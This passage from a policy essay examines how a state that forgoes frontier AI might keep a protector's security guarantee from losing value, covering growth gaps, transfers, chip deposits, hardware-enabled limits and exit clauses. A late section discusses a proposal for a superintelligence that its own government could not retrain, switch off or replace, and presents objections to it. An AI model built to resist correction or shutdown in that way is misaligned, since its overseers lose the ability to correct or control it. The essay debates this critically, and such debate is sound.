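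Most of these studies treat both a rise and a fall in an ally's power as warning signs. Johnson and Wolford suggest that a state that has grown much stronger may value a commitment less. This counts against the table's optimistic result for the case in which only the protector grows fast. The client's safety rises to 83 percent in that case, but only if the protector's will stays at 80.

### How far the record applies to faster growth

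The studies mostly cover ordinary growth, and their main measure would fail if growth were faster. If power followed output, a state growing at 10 percent a year in a world growing at 2 percent would cross the 10 percent threshold within two years, as would a client growing at 2 percent in a world growing at 10 percent. Nearly every alliance would soon count as changed, so the measure would no longer distinguish the ones in danger.

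It also can't show whether bigger changes do more damage. Leeds and Savun tried thresholds from 5 to 30 percent and drew the same conclusion each time, which makes the result more robust. But each test treats all changes above its threshold as one group, so a 40 percent change counts the same as a fourfold one. Multiplying the 88 percent by the size of an AI growth gap would therefore be meaningless.

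Some alliances have survived very large changes. South Korea was among the poorest countries in the world when it signed its treaty with the United States in 1953. It is now one of the richer ones, and the alliance has lasted more than seventy years. But growth made South Korea a more useful client, and both governments had decades to adapt. An AI growth gap would make the client less useful and might leave much less time. If one state's economy grows at 10 percent a year and another's at 2 percent, the ratio between them doubles in about nine years, which is roughly how long the average alliance in Leeds and Savun's sample lasted.

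The evidence is also thin for the kind of guarantee that matters most today. A 2023 report by FFI, Norway's defence research institute, argues that reliability studies are particularly unsuited to American alliances. They count only alliances tested by war, and there have been few wars between states since 1945. An alliance that deters every attack is therefore left out. The studies also require an ally to join the war, so sending only weapons or intelligence counts as failure. By that standard, Western aid to Ukraine since 2022 would not count as support.

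So the record gives a client reason to expect trouble when power shifts in either direction, but it doesn't show how much. After a shift, partners tended to break alliances rather than rewrite them. This may be the most useful finding for a client, because a faster shift would leave even less time for rewriting.

### What weakening protection is worth today

A client deciding whether to sign has to put a value on all the years of protection together. Suppose the safety it enjoys under the guarantee is worth v in the first year and then declines by a fraction r each year. If the client values next year's safety at δ times this year's, the total is

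V = v / (1 − δ × (1 − r))

If v is 1 and δ is 0.95, a guarantee that doesn't weaken is worth 0.95 in the second year, about 0.90 in the third, and 20 in total. If protection weakens by 5 percent a year, the second year is worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, the third about 0.81, and the total is only about 10. The table also shows how the result changes if the weakening starts later, as it would if AI took a decade to affect growth.

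| Protection each year | Change starts at once | Change starts after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 2% | 32 | 27 |
| Stays the same | 20 | 20 |
| Weakens by 5% | 10 | 14 |
| Weakens by 10% | 7 | 12 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real treaty, but it shows that even a slow decline can remove much of a guarantee's value. A guarantee that loses 5 percent of its strength a year still has more than three quarters of it after five years, and few people would call it broken, yet it is worth half as much as one that holds steady. A ten-year delay recovers a good part of the loss.

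Growth rates give a rough idea of which row applies. Suppose protection is proportional to the protector's strength relative to the rival's. If the rival grows at 4 percent and the protector at 2 percent, protection weakens by about 2 percent a year, and the guarantee is worth about 15. If the rival grows at 10 percent, protection weakens by about 7 percent a year, and the guarantee is worth about 8. If the two grow at the same rate, the guarantee keeps its full value of 20. This measure leaves out the client's fallback and the protector's will.

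The formula also shows when the client receives its protection. If the guarantee holds steady, half of its total value comes in roughly the first fourteen years. If it weakens by 10 percent a year, half comes in the first five. The disadvantage of not using frontier AI, by contrast, comes mostly later. In the full-automation scenario, a client that abstains is only 4 percent behind after five years, but behind by a factor of six after twenty.

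The client would therefore receive most of its protection before it had given most of what it owed in return. The government that signed the treaty could honestly call it a good bargain, but later governments would have increasing reason to leave it. A protector that foresaw this might insist on terms that made leaving difficult, and those terms would harm the client most in the years when its guarantee was weakest.

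## Terms that could keep a guarantee from losing value

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Finke, who surveyed the exit clauses of such treaties, notes that the treaty had no end date but let either side leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, the American economy was more than thirty times as large as Russia's, and Russia could do little except object.

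A client negotiating over frontier AI faces the same danger. Many terms would protect the client while the protector still needs its cooperation, but it is harder to find terms that would still bind the protector once it is far stronger.

### Sharing the growth

The protector could address the growth gap directly by letting the client use its frontier models or by paying it part of the proceeds from them.

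Access is the cheaper option, since a rich client that gets good models promptly should fall only slightly behind. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht proposed "compute-for-access". A country builds data centres, which AI companies badly need, and in return the companies guarantee it access at least as good as American commercial customers get. This standard would rise with the frontier, whereas a list of permitted models would soon be out of date. But the standard wouldn't cover models that developers keep for themselves. Chatham House similarly advises countries to trade their specialised capabilities for long-term access.

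A company can't keep such a promise if its government forbids it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026, customers in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The promise would therefore have to come from the government, and even that may not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

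Aarne and Petrie describe a way of sharing AI that the leading state could not take back. The leading state would install a copy of its model on secure chips in the other country, which could use the model privately but could not extract it or remove its safeguards. This would bind even a much stronger protector, but only for models it had already delivered. If deliveries stopped, the client's capability would stay fixed while the most advanced models kept improving.

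Payments raise a different problem. Suppose the protector's economy starts out ten times as large as the client's, and the client grows at 2 percent a year. The protector tops up the client's income to what it would have been if the client had grown as fast as the protector. The share of its output that it must pay in year t is

m × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + G))^t]

where m is the client's initial size relative to the protector, g is the client's growth rate and G is the protector's.

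| | Protector grows at 4% | Protector grows at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own output in year 20 (100 at the start) | 149 | 149 |
| Transfer needed in year 20 | 71 | 524 |
| Transfer in year 5 as a share of protector's output | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Transfer in year 20 as a share of protector's output | 3.2% | 7.8% |

The protector could afford this. Even after paying 7.8 percent, it would be six times as rich as when it signed. But most rich countries have never met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, so voters seem unlikely to accept ten times that for one ally. The client would also get more than three quarters of its income from another government's budget, which would make it very hard to disagree with that government.

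Closing only the military gap would be much cheaper. Suppose the rival starts at the client's size, grows at 10 percent a year and spends 2 percent of its output on its forces. If the client also spends 2 percent, matching the rival in year 20 would take an extra 10.5 units of spending, equal to 0.16 percent of the protector's output that year. The protector could also pay in advance. If a fund earned 10 percent a year, a deposit worth 2 percent of the protector's current annual output would cover the military gap for twenty years. Prepaying the full income top-up would take about a year of the protector's output.

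A fund that the client already holds is far better than a promise of yearly payments, as long as the protector can't seize it. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, so the client should not keep the money in the protector's banks. But a fund that earned 10 percent a year would probably have to own shares in AI companies, most of which would be in the protector's country. Forethought suggests that middle powers buy such shares in return for guarantees of access, but those shares could be seized too. Even a safe fund would help only if someone were willing to sell the client modern weapons.

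### Limits on everyone

If the protector and the rival hold back too, there is much less growth to share. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what holding back would involve. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Runs above 10^22 operations need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on training.

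Countries could keep using existing AI, so some growth gap might still open between those with many chips and those with few. The gap would probably be modest, since the client could use the same models as everyone else.

The client would have little say in running the agreement. The governing council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others. Other countries can recommend amendments, but only the council can adopt them. Inspections of suspicious sites need the council's consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, with full access to the agreement's data. An American ally would have to trust the United States to monitor China and to admit any violations of its own.

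That arrangement works best while the two powers are evenly matched. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two blocs, either of which could abandon it to race for dominance. In a simplified version, keeping the current balance is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. A bloc with a 75 percent chance of winning should stay in the agreement if it thinks the risk of catastrophe from racing is above 11 percent. A bloc that is further ahead, with a 95 percent chance of winning, should stay only if it thinks that risk is above 30 percent.

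*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different model. In that model, a moratorium is more likely to be in a state's own interest when the winner's advantage is small, and the crucial variable is how bad the state thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be.

Mutual limits can therefore stop the protector from becoming far stronger, but they are unlikely to restrain it once it has. They also need preparation. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking AI hardware now and keep the chip supply chain concentrated in a few countries. A client in that supply chain has its own reasons to want the same.

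### Hardware that enforces a balance

Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would make limits harder to break. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could prove what the chip had computed or block any computation that broke the agreed rules. States that don't trust each other could build the enclosures for each other's chips. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of a thousand compromised devices.

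Such chips could support what Aarne and Petrie call balance of power guarantees, which keep any state from getting too far ahead in AI. Most of the versions they discuss have a loophole. If the rules capped the size of training runs, a state with more chips could use the spare ones to search for better algorithms. If they capped the capabilities of models, that state could run more copies of a permitted model. A cap on total computing power would deal with both problems, and inspectors could check it by tracking chips, without special hardware.

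States could also cap their armed forces at roughly today's size. A cap would limit how much wealth they turn into weapons without limiting their growth, which makes it attractive to a leading state. But Aarne and Petrie warn that if technology and economic strength diverge greatly, "this kind of guarantee could become insufficient". The fast-growing rival in the earlier example could outbuild the client with one year's spending. If such a rival can break the cap within a few years, the cap gives the client mainly a warning. A country might also quickly convert a large fleet of civilian drones to military use.

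The strongest version gives states a veto over each other's computing. If every chip needed a regularly renewed licence from each bloc, the client's bloc could shut down the protector's data centres by refusing to renew. Unlike leverage from trade or troops, this leverage would not shrink with the client's economy, and it would grow as the protector relied more on AI. For the same reason, the protector would be very reluctant to accept it. Aarne and Petrie also describe a safer design in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. That prevents abuse by a single government but lets the protector license its own chips.

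The hardware would probably bind a protector that had outgrown everyone else for longer than a treaty would. If changes to the rules needed the signatures of most members, the protector could not rewrite them alone, however rich it was. To escape, it would have to make chips without the second processor or find a flaw that let it disable the processor. No country has a complete supply chain for advanced chips, so making its own would take time and give other states a chance to react. But a protector with very advanced AI might rebuild the missing parts of the supply chain, and a hidden flaw could free it at once while everyone else's chips remained restricted. The technology also doesn't exist yet and may take several years to develop.

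### Binding the stronger side

Some proposals accept that one state will pull far ahead and try to limit what it can do with its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not destroy them if it gained an overwhelming advantage through AI. A client could need similar reassurance from its protector, especially if only the protector grows fast and the client has no other defence against it.

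In Patell and Guest's model, a state keeps its promise if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. Governments often create such a loss by making promises in public, so that breaking them damages their reputation. Patell and Guest identify a "power shift problem" with this approach. The gain from breaking the promise rises with the state's power, while the loss may shrink, because a state that dominates the world has less need of a good reputation. Leaders also change, so a client might trust the president who signs but know nothing about the one in office twenty years later.

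Spending money to show good intentions works even less well. An aggressive state would pay to look harmless until it was strong enough to strike, and once it had paid, it would have no further reason to hold back.

Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising, because a state loses its deposit only if it breaks its promise. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This fits well with compute-for-access, since a client that hosts its protector's data centres already holds something valuable. The client could try to extend the arrangement to the guarantee itself, so that the protector would lose the chips if it failed to fight, but the two governments might well disagree about whether an attack had occurred.

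The deposit has to grow with the protector's economy. A deposit worth 5 percent of the protector's output today would be worth only 0.7 percent after twenty years of 10 percent annual growth. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A protector strong enough to crush the client might also be able to take the chips back by force. The host would have some protection, though not much, because the protector would have to seize the chips before the host could destroy them.

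Under foreclosure, the protector goes further and tries to make the harmful action impossible. It could build AI systems that lack dangerous military capabilities or refuse to use them against other states. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to confirm that no secret system existed without these limits. Even a system that refused to design weapons might invent things that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

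Similar limits on weapons could hurt the client. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which would fire only in response to an attack, and weapons that stop working if they cross into another country's territory. A protector armed mostly with the second kind could not hit the rival's airfields during an invasion of the client. They also suggest giving the US Congress more control over the use of force, which would reassure states that fear an American attack but might delay American help. Measures that prevent a protector from attacking its client can also make the protector less likely to fight for it.

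Forethought makes the most ambitious proposal, in which middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would demand that future American superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The commitment could also require the United States to keep sharing its AI and other technology. Forethought argues that this might be a small sacrifice for the United States, which could still get as rich as it liked and has no great wish to conquer its allies.

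If it worked, this would pass the test better than anything else here, because the AI would refuse however strong its owner became. But Forethought objects that the American government would be truly bound only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it, change the relevant laws or bomb the data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine. Patell and Guest add that people may need to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and that a method for locking in respect for sovereignty could lock in something terrible instead.

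The other objection is that verification would take more than inspecting the AI's training. The client would also need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

Forethought suggests a weaker version that lasts two years, to get other countries through a short period of very fast progress. That seems more acceptable to the United States, but it is far too short for a client worried about the next twenty years. An AI that refuses to attack the client also would not necessarily defend it against anyone else.

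As a modest first step, developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This would not bind anyone for long, but Patell and Guest argue that reassurance does not have to be perfect. If other states doubt that an overwhelming advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary, a small increase in trust could be enough to prevent a war. A client deciding whether to give up its own AI should probably require stronger reassurance.

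### Review, exit and a working fallback

A client that can't rely on its protector's commitments can try to limit how long its own commitments last. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI expire after five years unless its members agree to extend it for two years or agree on conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement with no end date and reviews every three years. Under their proposal, any state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. It could still face sabotage or military strikes if others believed it was building superintelligence.

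Scher and colleagues have good reason for this, since they think a single violation could kill everyone. But without chips, the right to leave is almost worthless to a client whose guarantee is failing. Even if hardware were for sale, the allied frontier project that Leicht described to Reed would take four years.

With a short term, the protector has to win the client's consent again every few years. But even in the full-automation scenario, a review after five years would find nothing alarming yet, so reviews should look at what the newest AI systems can do and how quickly growth in the leading economies is accelerating, as well as the size of the gap.

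The client should also have the treaty address the growth gap explicitly. International law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A government that had read the argument about growth gaps could hardly claim that it did not foresee one. The treaty could instead let the client resume using frontier AI once the ratio of the rival's economy to its own reaches 1.5 times its level at signing. If the rival grew at 10 percent a year and the client at 2 percent, that would take about five and a half years. If the rival grew at 4 percent, it would take about 21 years.

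A client could also ask that its promise to abstain lapse unless both sides renew it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar default. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The protector could still threaten to withdraw its troops if the client let the promise lapse, but the client would not need the protector's permission.

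None of this helps unless the client can restart. That ability also gives the other side a reason to keep rewarding restraint, as Spaniel argued about nuclear weapons. Keeping skilled people is the cheapest part of preserving the ability to restart. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A client could employ a few hundred good researchers on safety and small-scale training for a tiny fraction of its defence budget. It could also send them to a joint project like the American-led one that Belfield proposes, whose members would have to share information about training runs. The allies would still have to agree on who made decisions and who got access.

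Computing power costs more, but running existing models on it in the meantime can justify the expense. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. A client that already had a large data centre would save most of that time and would not have to ask anyone for chips.

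Downloaded open models would cover part of the gap at first, but less of it in security work. Woodward and Rogoyski report on British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about twenty times.

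A client will find it easiest to get these terms before the gap opens. In the example with 10 percent growth, the client's economy falls from 10 percent of the protector's to about 2 percent in twenty years, and its trade, troops and diplomatic support may matter less to the protector as a result. Forethought argues that the United States currently needs its allies' chips and equipment to stay ahead of China, and that the allies could threaten to supply China instead. That might work for some European countries, but it would be a weak threat from Japan or Taiwan, which want protection mainly from China.

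Uncertainty gives the client another early advantage. If the protector sees only a one in ten chance of 10 percent growth, a promise to pay 7.8 percent of its output in that event has an expected cost of about 0.8 percent. The protector might agree to that today but would resist it once the growth had arrived. By then it could also easily break the promise, so the client should use its early leverage to get things delivered at the start, such as money in a fund it controls, chips on its own territory and copies of models that nobody can switch off.
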